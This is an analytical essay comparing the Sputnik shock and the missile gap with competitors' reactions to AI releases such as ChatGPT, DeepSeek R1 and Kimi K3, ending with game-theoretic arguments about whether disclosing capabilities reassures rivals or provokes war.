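The United States and the Soviet Union had both announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) describes the CIA's warnings to the White House. In March 1957 intelligence analysts wrote that the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite that year and would probably make a major effort to be first. In July a Soviet scientist told a colleague to expect the launch in September or October. The CIA predicted the right year but never had a firm date.

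Six days after the launch, CIA director Allen Dulles told President Eisenhower and his advisers that it had not come as a surprise, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957). The minutes contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues, who write that the launch caught policymakers by surprise. But Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, admitted that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than he and his colleagues had thought.

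Officials had also foreseen that coming second would hurt American prestige. Nelson Rockefeller, then an adviser to Eisenhower, warned in May 1955 that this was "a race that we cannot afford to lose". But Eisenhower cared more about keeping the satellite separate from the missile programmes, so that it would neither slow them nor expose military technology. He therefore chose the navy's Vanguard rocket, which would not be ready before 1958, over an army proposal that could have flown a year earlier. He also wanted to establish the right to fly satellites over other countries without permission, because the United States hoped to use satellites for spying. Sputnik flew over almost every country without protest, and according to NASA, Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had done them "a good turn, unintentionally".

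Most Americans knew none of this. The New York Times ran 279 articles mentioning the satellite between 6 and 31 October, according to Wikipedia's *Sputnik crisis*. Politicians had their own reasons to sound alarmed. Democrats accused Eisenhower of skimping on defence, though Time's *The Race to Come* noted that the Democratic Congress had just cut the defence budget by about $2 billion against his wishes.

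On 9 October Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He meant it, partly because photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956, suggested that the Soviets were not far ahead in ICBMs. In November Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but he refused. Revealing it would have meant admitting to illegal flights over a country that had already rejected his Open Skies offer of mutual inspection from the air. The public remained alarmed because it had only his word, which few people believed.

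### New effort and old plans

At the Council meeting on 10 October, Eisenhower told his officials to say that they had a good satellite plan and were going to stick to it. According to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, Khrushchev regarded Sputnik as a "scientific amusement" until the outcry in the American press persuaded him to go ahead with another satellite. Sputnik 2, which weighed about half a ton and carried a dog, went up on 3 November. Within days the Pentagon changed the American plan, authorising the army to prepare a satellite, Explorer, in case Vanguard failed.

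Vanguard exploded on its launch pad on 6 December in front of television cameras. The minutes show that the rocket was already on its way to Florida on 9 October for a test planned for December. Sputnik mainly increased the number of people watching, so the failure is weak evidence for the theory that a close public race makes competitors careless.

The most alarming official report of that autumn was also commissioned before Sputnik. In the spring of 1957 Eisenhower asked a committee, first led by the lawyer Rowan Gaither, to study fallout shelters. The committee widened its subject and reported on 7 November that Soviet ICBMs might leave American bombers almost completely vulnerable by 1959. It recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of this. On 20 December the Washington Post published the secret report's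 main points under a headline that described the country as in "grave peril", as quoted in the University of Oregon's *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise*. In January 1958 Eisenhower asked Congress for roughly $1.3 billion more for defence that year, while the committee's plan would have cost almost $9 billion a year on average.

| Area | Before Sputnik | After Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| First satellite | Vanguard, due in 1958 | Explorer added in November 1957; in orbit on 31 January 1958 |
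| ICBMs | Atlas a top priority since 1955; first test flight in June 1957 | More Atlas and Titan missiles ordered; work on the cheaper Minuteman approved in 1958 |
| Submarine missiles | Polaris under development since 1956 | Schedule brought forward; first patrol in November 1960 |
| Spy satellites | Slow air force development | Corona, a faster project with the CIA, approved in February 1958 |
| Military research | Divided among the armed services | Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) created in February 1958, with about $520 million to start |
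| Civilian space | An aeronautics committee with about $100 million a year | NASA, built around that committee, opened in October 1958 |
| Education | Federal aid proposals stuck in Congress | National Defense Education Act of September 1958, worth about $1 billion |

Sputnik therefore had the most effect on space and education, where it led to new institutions and led Congress to approve spending it had resisted. The large missile programmes already existed, and Sputnik expanded them and sped them up.

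The shock's effect also depended on people using it. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, held hearings within weeks and championed the law that created NASA. The Space Review's *LBJ's Space Race* argues that he forced Eisenhower into a public race the president did not want. NASA gives more weight to Eisenhower's cautious space policies, which had taken shape before the launch. The most expensive part of the space race came later. NASA's budget passed $5 billion a year in the mid-1960s because President Kennedy had decided in May 1961, a month after the Soviet Union put the first person in orbit, to send people to the moon.

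### Missiles like sausages

On 26 August 1957, the Soviet news agency Tass announced the successful test of an ICBM and said that missiles could now reach any part of the world. When a congressional subcommittee asked the CIA about this, the agency's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny it. The launch of Sputnik then proved that the rocket worked.

Sputnik's launch did not show how many rockets of that kind the Soviet Union had, and Khrushchev made his own claims about the number. He said that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and in November 1959 he told journalists that a single plant had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. His son Sergei, a rocket engineer, later recalled asking him how he could say such things when the country had only two or three missiles. Khrushchev answered that what mattered was that the Americans believed it,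 because then they would not attack.

They believed it, partly because of the satellite. *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a 1968 CIA paper, accepted that the agency's estimates had contributed to the scare but blamed the impression made by Soviet missile tests and space flights from the summer of 1957. Because the Soviet Union had orbited a satellite before anyone else, it seemed capable of mass-producing the rocket that had launched it.

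American intelligence had to estimate the size of a force it could not see. The figures for the first two estimates below come from the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes at some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 at some time in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 35 on launchers in mid-1960, and 140 to 200 in mid-1961 |
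| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at the time, and 75 to 125 in mid-1963 |

The figures of 100 and 500 were round numbers rather than counts. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that analysts had chosen them and then asked how soon the Soviet Union could reach them. The analysts did not know whether it was running a crash programme or an orderly one. Around the end of 1959, after long pauses and some failures in Soviet testing, the American agencies began to disagree. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, produced more accurate estimates of the ICBM force.

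By the summer of 1960, the Americans had searched hard for Soviet missiles and found very little. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* from that year says that analysts had no direct evidence of the rate of missile production and could not positively identify any operational launch site apart from the test ranges. This did not reassure everyone, because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union before Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960 and Eisenhower ended the flights.

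That summer John F. Kennedy was running for president and accusing the Republicans of letting a "missile gap" open. According to Military Wiki, Dulles briefed him and his running mate, Johnson, on the differing estimates in July. Nobody could yet prove that the gap was imaginary, and Eisenhower was unwilling to publish the evidence he had. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the scare influenced a very close election and set a pattern for the arms race that lasted through the Cold War.

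### What the satellites found

In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a Corona satellite. That one mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. When Kennedy took office, his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, went through the photographs with his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who had strongly believed in the missile gap. The Soviet launchers were large and should have been easy to spot, but the two men found none. Gilpatric told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 they had concluded that the gap was in America's favour. McNamara told reporters this at an informal meeting, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on the opposite claim.

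The intelligence agencies did not formally revise their estimate until September 1961, when they produced *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). By then they believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviet Union was most likely to put ICBMs, and many of the sites they had suspected turned out to be empty. They concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the first ICBMs and wait for a better model, because the first one worked but was too cumbersome to deploy widely. The air force's intelligence chief still disagreed with the low number and put the force at about 50 launchers. Even the low estimate was probably too high, since Emery-Xu and colleagues list four missiles for the Soviet Union in 1961 and 40 for the United States.

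The photographs were less comforting for Europeans. They confirmed that the Soviet Union had deployed medium-range missiles on a large scale, and analysts estimated 250 to 300 launchers, mostly within range of NATO countries. Khrushchev had built many missiles, but very few could reach the United States.

### How much the bluff added to the American build-up

Eisenhower's last budget provided for about 540 Minuteman missiles and 19 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each, for a total of about 844. McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) listed 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 41 submarines with 656 more, nearly twice as many in total. Eisenhower might have ordered more had he stayed in office, so the increase cannot all be attributed to Kennedy, but the alarm after 1957 had already raised Eisenhower's own figure.

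McNamara said in the same speech that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more accurately what the Soviet Union planned to build. He said that he and other planners followed a rule of assuming "a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. Under that rule, secrecy leads planners to prepare for a larger enemy force, and boasting makes such a force seem more plausible. Khrushchev's boasts made the Americans cautious, as he had wanted, but also led them to build against the force he claimed to have.

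The timing complicates this explanation. In March 1961, after McNamara had told reporters there was no gap, Kennedy asked Congress to raise the number of Polaris submarines from 19 to 29. The argument over Minuteman continued after the September estimate. If fear of existing Soviet missiles had been the only cause, the build-up should have slowed once the photographs came in.

Other causes kept the American missile buildup going. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric recalled that the air force had first asked for several thousand Minuteman missiles and then for 2,000, partly because it feared losing ground to the navy. He and McNamara recommended 1,000, which the air force found very hard to accept. Kennedy had also promised voters more missiles. And the photographs could show what the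 Soviet Union had built but not what it would build. The September estimate was that the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963.

Accurate information probably did help McNamara hold the number to 1,000, since the air force would have had a much stronger case if the Soviet Union had really had hundreds of ICBMs. But by the time it arrived, politicians, officers and manufacturers had spent three years committing themselves to a large programme, and the total did not fall back to Eisenhower's plan. The Soviet Union later built its own large force. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected that it would have 600 to 700 operational launchers in the 1968 fiscal year.

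### Telling Khrushchev that the Americans knew

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric spoke to businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts. He said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles of all kinds, and that even after a surprise attack it could strike back with a force "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first". He did not mention satellites, but he could only have said this with confidence if he knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

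The speech was a deliberate disclosure. Kennedy read it beforehand, his national security adviser wrote parts of it, and the secretary of state made changes. Gilpatric said it was meant to convince the Soviet Union that the United States would not give way over Berlin, where the East German government had put up the Wall in August, and to persuade NATO allies to spend more on conventional forces. He thought it worked on the allies, because his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers became easier. Its effect on Berlin is doubtful. Khrushchev had already withdrawn his deadline for a settlement four days before the speech, and American and Soviet tanks faced each other in the city a week after it.

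Some historians think the speech also helped bring Soviet missiles to Cuba. Khrushchev had been using an imaginary ICBM force to pressure the West and discourage an attack. Once the Americans announced they were not fooled, he needed real missiles that could reach the United States. His new ICBM would not be ready in quantity for some time, but he had hundreds of medium-range missiles that could hit American cities from Cuba. In May 1962 he decided to send missiles there. The plan called for about 40 launchers, which might have doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles able to reach the American mainland.

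He had good reason to worry about exposure, because the photographs that reassured the United States also made the Soviet Union less safe. The September estimate described the Soviet ICBM sites as "soft", meaning they had little protection against a nuclear explosion. A few unprotected sites are a tempting target once the enemy knows where they are. That same month Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, sketched a plan for a surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces in case the Berlin crisis led to war. Kennedy did not adopt it, but officials could consider such a plan partly because they now knew how small the Soviet force was.

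The speech may not have mattered much. Khrushchev had always known how few missiles he had, so Gilpatric told him only that the Americans knew too, and newspapers had reported similar remarks by McNamara in February. Seven months passed between the speech and the decision on Cuba. Khrushchev had announced the 50-megaton bomb test of 30 October before Gilpatric spoke, so the test was not a response to the speech.

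Khrushchev had other motives too. The United States had backed an invasion of Cuba in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow its government. It was also putting its own missiles in Turkey. In his memoirs, Khrushchev said he mainly wanted to protect Cuba, though he added that the missiles would have evened the balance of power. During the crisis, John McCone, who had succeeded Dulles at the CIA, listed the likely Soviet purposes in his *Memorandum for Discussion* (1962). The first on his list was to give Cuba the means to retaliate. Gilpatric did not think the missiles would have changed the strategic balance much. He told WGBH, for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, that he saw them as an important tactical step that would complicate American dealings with NATO and over Berlin.

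The weakness Khrushchev wanted to repair would have existed without Gilpatric's speech, and the American build-up was making it worse every month. The speech probably added some urgency, because Khrushchev could no longer rely on his bluff while he waited for the new missiles.

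## ChatGPT and DeepSeek: how competitors reacted to AI releases

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a month Google was treating it as an emergency. Like Sputnik, the chatbot surprised the public much more than it surprised specialists. Google already had a similar system and knew most of the research behind ChatGPT, so it did not need OpenAI to show that such a chatbot was possible.

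### What was new about ChatGPT

In March 2022, almost two years after its GPT-3 paper, OpenAI described how it used human ratings to train language models to follow instructions. ChatGPT let anyone chat with a model trained this way for free. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, but had not released it widely.

Some OpenAI employees doubted that ChatGPT would succeed, according to a New York Times column carried by Khaleej Times. BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had released a few months earlier, had flopped, and Meta had withdrawn another AI project, Galactica, after three days. Some employees were also unimpressed by a chatbot built on a two-year-old model.

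Competitors learned from ChatGPT's release that the public wanted a chatbot. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023. Fortune compared it to the iPod, which changed its industry without being the first portable music player.

### Google, Microsoft and the investors

Google's managers saw ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search engine, according to a New York Times report relayed by SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, moved several teams onto new AI products. The Decoder cites reports that Google planned more than 20 such products for 2023 and wanted, within months, to add generative AI, which produces text and images, to every service with over a billion users.

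Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The New York Times had reported in January that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. This is fairly direct evidence that a competitor's success can make a company less careful.

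Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI in January 2023, which news reports put at $10 billion. It had first invested $1 billion in 2019, and in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, newspapers reported that the two companies were in advanced talks about more funding. ChatGPT's success therefore did not start the negotiations, though it may have improved OpenAI's terms.

In China, Baidu launched Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and Alibaba followed with a chatbot in April. Institutes under China's science ministry counted 28 large language models launched there in 2022 and 19 in roughly the first five months of 2023. That pace would have produced about 46 over the whole year, about 60% more than in 2022, but Chinese developers were clearly already releasing many models before ChatGPT.

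ChatGPT may have mattered more to newcomers. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, raised nearly $300 million in its first two funding rounds that year, according to Egypt Independent. DeepSeek was also founded in 2023, although the hedge fund behind it had been buying large numbers of AI chips for years.

Stanford University's AI Index found that private investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, even though private investment in AI as a whole fell. Part of the boom therefore came from investors moving money from other kinds of AI into generative AI, which ChatGPT had made popular.

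### What Anthropic gained by waiting

Anthropic could have released a chatbot first. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. The company began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller.

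Amodei gave a fuller explanation in a February 2026 podcast interview, NDTV reported. He said Anthropic had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Because Anthropic waited, he said, "probably the world gained a few months", though the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

According to a Reuters investigation carried by Inside Retail, rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI anyway in mid-November 2022, and Altman told staff to prepare a competing product as fast as possible. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. OpenAI was already working on an assistant and, separately, on a chat interface. Its managers had considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

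If Anthropic could have launched Claude at the start of June 2022, its restraint delayed the first popular chatbot by up to six months. If the rumour had never reached OpenAI and the March plan had held, the delay would have been more than nine months. Both figures assume that Claude would have become popular. The public might have ignored a chatbot from a little-known company, as it had ignored BlenderBot, in which case Anthropic's restraint caused very little delay.

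Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back could not persuade other companies to wait, because Anthropic did not disclose it publicly until after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI heard only that a competitor had a chatbot, which was a reason to hurry. It is hard to say whether a public promise to hold Claude back would have calmed Altman. He would have had to believe the promise, and he would also have learned from it that OpenAI could release a chatbot first.

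### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering. The company published graphs showing that o1's accuracy improved with more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and with more time to think. But OpenAI showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

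DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1 appeared. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1, and published both the model and an account of how it had trained it. R1 and o1 both scored about 79% on a set of difficult mathematics problems used to help select the American Olympiad team.

DeepSeek could learn from o1 that long reasoning was worth the extra computation, that reinforcement learning produced it, and what scores to aim for. It could not learn OpenAI's algorithm, data or reward rules, or collect o1's full reasoning to train on, apart from a few examples that OpenAI had published.

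Hiding the reasoning protected OpenAI less than it might have hoped. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that R1-Zero learned to reason without any examples of reasoning written by people. DeepSeek gave it problems with answers that software could check and rewarded it for correct answers and for using the required format.

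Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets four right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. The training algorithm subtracts this average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the words in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Over many problems, R1-Zero began to write longer chains of reasoning and to check its own work, because doing so led to more correct answers.

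R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer training process for R1, which began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI, though it acknowledged that the web text used to train the underlying model included some AI-written material.

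DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it was already using this kind of training on mathematics. Newspapers had also been reporting since late 2023 that OpenAI was working on reasoning. The o1 release probably led DeepSeek to put more effort into existing work. American companies reacted similarly. Reuters reports that Amodei redirected Anthropic's researchers towards reasoning models around the end of 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success. Anthropic released one in February 2025, five months after o1. This is good evidence that showing a result can redirect a capable competitor even when the leader hides the most useful part of the method.

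### The American reaction to R1

American investors took a week to react to R1. On Monday 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value. The loss of almost $600 billion was the largest any company had ever suffered in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" the day before, and President Trump described it as a wake-up call.

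Much of the alarm was about cost. DeepSeek had reported spending under $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1, and people compared this with the billions that American companies were spending. The figure had been public since December. It excluded earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of chips.

In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that people were "way overreacting". He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling roughly fourfold each year. At that rate, a model of the same quality trained six to twelve months later should cost between half and a quarter as much, and he thought DeepSeek's roughly fit that trend. He saw one new development, which was that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier.

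Amodei had considered DeepSeek the likely leader in China for over a year. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites an account in which senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations admitted that DeepSeek had surprised them. Eisenhower's officials, by contrast, had expected a Soviet satellite.

Amodei called for tighter export controls. He wanted the United States to stop selling China the H20, a chip that was poor for training models but good for running them. Like Bostrom, he wanted a lead large enough to leave time for safety work, and suggested using six months of a two-year lead for it. Others concluded instead that controls had failed or had taught Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. The Trump administration restricted H20 sales in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July.

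There is little sign that R1 changed American spending plans. Microsoft had already announced on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan, the day after R1's release, too soon to be a response.

R1 did make OpenAI more open in one way. OpenAI had hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since September 2024, but in February 2025 it began showing them a more detailed version. It had less to protect once DeepSeek had published its method and let people read R1's reasoning in full.

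### Did the news bring releases forward?

We can roughly estimate the most that a competitor's news could have sped up a company by comparing the company's plans before the news with what it did afterwards. We can make this comparison for three of OpenAI's releases.

| OpenAI release | Competitor's news | Earlier plan | Actual date | Longest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Rumour about Claude | March 2023 | 30 November 2022 | About three and a half months |
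| o3-mini, a reasoning model | DeepSeek's R1 | Around the end of January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | None, or a few days |
| GPT-5.2 | Google's Gemini 3 | Later in December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | Under three weeks |

Altman had said in December 2024 when o3-mini would come out, so its release 11 days after R1 only looked like a response. GPT-5.2 is a harder case. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) noted that Altman declared a "code red" in early December 2025, three years after ChatGPT had led Google to do the same. Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's best model on several tests. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* cites a report from The Verge that GPT-5.2 was ready and that OpenAI had planned to launch it later that month.

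OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the company had declared code reds before to focus staff on one goal (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). But some employees reportedly wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it further (IBTimes UK, *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*, 2025). If so, OpenAI gave up some development time under pressure from a competitor. Altman later thought Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared.

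In all three cases, OpenAI had already built most of what it released, so competitors' news changed the launch dates more than the underlying technology. The effect can grow afterwards, because an earlier launch brings in customers and money, as ChatGPT's did on a large scale, and these pay for the next model.

Launch dates also don't show changes inside a company. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would need dated records of how each company divided its staff and computing power just before and after a competitor's news. They would also need a comparison group that did not hear the news, which is impossible with a famous launch. Leaks are more useful because they reach only some companies, though researchers would still have to find out which companies had heard what.

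### Kimi K3

A shock similar to that of January 2025 followed on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Moonshot said the model was competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5, perhaps the strongest public model at the time, and clearly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*). Moonshot also promised to let anyone download K3 by 27 July.

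Estimates that China was six to twelve months behind in AI had reassured American leaders. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that this lead was gone. Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the frontier for another six months.

Share indexes in South Korea and Taiwan fell by more than 6% the next day (*US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances*, 2026). Shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 7%, even though it reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. Investors had already been selling chip shares before K3 appeared, so the model does not explain the whole fall.

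Closer examination made K3 look less impressive. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing centres found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind the closed frontier overall, and more likely six, and thought its benchmark scores overstated its abilities. Moonshot's announcement had therefore made the gap look smaller than it was, and in the safety models, competitors are tempted to cut corners when the gap looks small.

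Many commentators treated K3 as proof of what they already believed, much as Johnson had used Sputnik. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, blamed restrictions on data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models. TNW's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose"* reported that the investor Vinod Khosla also blamed immigration policy, and that the critic Gary Marcus wanted Congress to investigate the industry's spending.

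It is unclear whether K3 made the leading companies speed up, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already building their next models when it appeared. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that twelve days after the release, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, with Anthropic's support, asked the American government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. The petition may have been unrelated to K3, but the release had evidently not persuaded those employees that their companies should hurry.

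### Feasibility, customers and prestige

These releases gave competitors different reasons to act. OpenAI's o1 mainly showed that a technique worked, and Anthropic and DeepSeek put more effort into it. Google responded with products to ChatGPT, which had mainly shown that there was a market. R1 and K3 also threatened American prestige, which drew politicians into the debate and prompted comparisons to Sputnik.

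Share prices help to separate the last two effects. Z.ai, which sells a competing Chinese model, lost almost 30% of its value in a day, apparently because shareholders were worried about losing customers. If K3 had mattered mainly as proof of Chinese skill, investors might have bid up other Chinese AI companies. Users on Chinese social media, meanwhile, expressed national pride. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes a blogger who called the model a "source of our glory".

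A bare statement about an unreleased model can show anyone who believes it that such a model is feasible, and it can damage a competitor's prestige. But it doesn't prove demand or take customers away, so much of the reaction to ChatGPT and K3 would not follow such a statement. OpenAI announced the unreleased o3 a month before R1 came out, with more impressive scores than R1's, and no market panic followed. The comparison is imperfect, since investors expected progress from OpenAI but not from a little-known Chinese company.

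A rumour about Claude led OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT in 2022 because Altman was afraid that Anthropic would launch first. This doesn't necessarily show that news of an unreleased model is enough to make competitors speed up. A company that keeps its best model for internal use doesn't pose the threat of a competing launch, unless competitors think the model will help it build better products later. That worry is more reasonable now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

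Reactions to announcements of this kind are already difficult to trace. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped a leading index of model ability. Outsiders could not yet use the model, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI #192*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 less than three weeks later. The company may have wanted to answer Google, or the model may simply have been ready. OpenAI also had reason to impress people just before Anthropic's stock-market listing, which Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI's Latest Model Release*, expected within two days of the launch.

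The reactions of Google, OpenAI and their shareholders are a poor guide to how a foreign defence ministry would respond to news of an unreleased model, because governments have no chatbot customers to lose. The ministry would care about what the model could do to its networks and weapons, and about how long it has to prepare.

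## The argument that transparency reassures

A defence ministry that knows little about a foreign AI project still has to decide how much to spend, what to build and whether to prepare an attack. People who favour disclosure expect such a ministry to assume the worst, and they think the resulting fear pushes governments to race or attack. They also expect the ministry to believe an honest account of the project and to find it less alarming than its own guesses.

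The missile gap supports the first part of this argument, since McNamara planned against the worst plausible Soviet force and the United States built more missiles than it needed. But ignorance can also make a government complacent. Before August 1949, American analysts knew little about the Soviet bomb and thought it was years away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. If a government is not yet afraid, disclosure can't reassure it and might alarm it.

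### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight when both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would inflict losses worth 10 on each side. War is then worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, so both would prefer any division that gives the first between 50 and 70. Explaining war means identifying what stops them from agreeing on such a division.

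One obstacle is private information. Suppose the second country has secretly improved its army, so the first country's real chance of winning is only 30%. The second country now expects 60 from a war, while the first still expects 50. Together they want 110, but there is only 100 to divide. If the first country learned the truth, it would expect only 20 from a war, and any division that gave it between 20 and 40 would suit both.

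Disclosure can prevent a war of this kind, but Fearon explained why states often fail to disclose. Every state wants its opponent to think it is strong, so the opponent learns nothing from a claim that any state could easily make. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply claimed to be strong. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but that would have made winning harder. A state can make its claims believable by doing something that a weaker or less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but this may make war more likely.

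AI companies can easily demonstrate some of their strengths, for example by publishing a mathematical proof too difficult for a much weaker model to find. But reassuring rivals usually requires proving that a capability or a secret project does not exist, which no demonstration can do.

The other main obstacle is the commitment problem. Suppose a declining country has a 70% chance of winning a war today but would have only a 10% chance next year. The disputed territory yields 10 a year for ten years, and war costs each side 15. Fighting now is worth 55 to the declining country. If it waits, the rising country can offer it the whole first year's income of 10. After that the rising country can keep everything, because its rival would not pay 15 to fight for a 10% chance of the remaining 90. The declining country therefore attacks now.

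Both countries would prefer a guaranteed 60-40 split in the declining country's favor to a war today, from which the rising country expects only 15. But nobody can guarantee that the rising country will keep to the deal once it is stronger. Both countries already know every number in this example, so further disclosure would not help.

### Secrecy and completion dates

States may also gain from keeping their strength uncertain. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, modelled two states that begin with no secrets and choose how much to arm before they bargain. Each has reason to keep the other unsure of its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. The intuition is that an opponent that knows a state's exact strength can offer it just enough to keep it from fighting, while an opponent in doubt may offer more. A leading AI project that discloses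 its capabilities may therefore give away bargaining power, and its government will probably want something in return.

Some facts are also more dangerous to reveal than others. Bas and Coe modelled a strong state that receives imperfect intelligence about a weaker state's arms programme. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model, the programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does. If this carries over to AI, rivals should care less about whether a project exists than about when it will finish. A government that expected a foreign breakthrough in two years would be calmer if it learned that ten was more realistic, but learning that a breakthrough was closer than expected would make a government more inclined to attack.

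### The German bomb

The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 President Roosevelt approved the construction of full-scale plants to produce bomb material. That same month the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, that a bomb would take years, and Speer settled for modest support of reactor research. The German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

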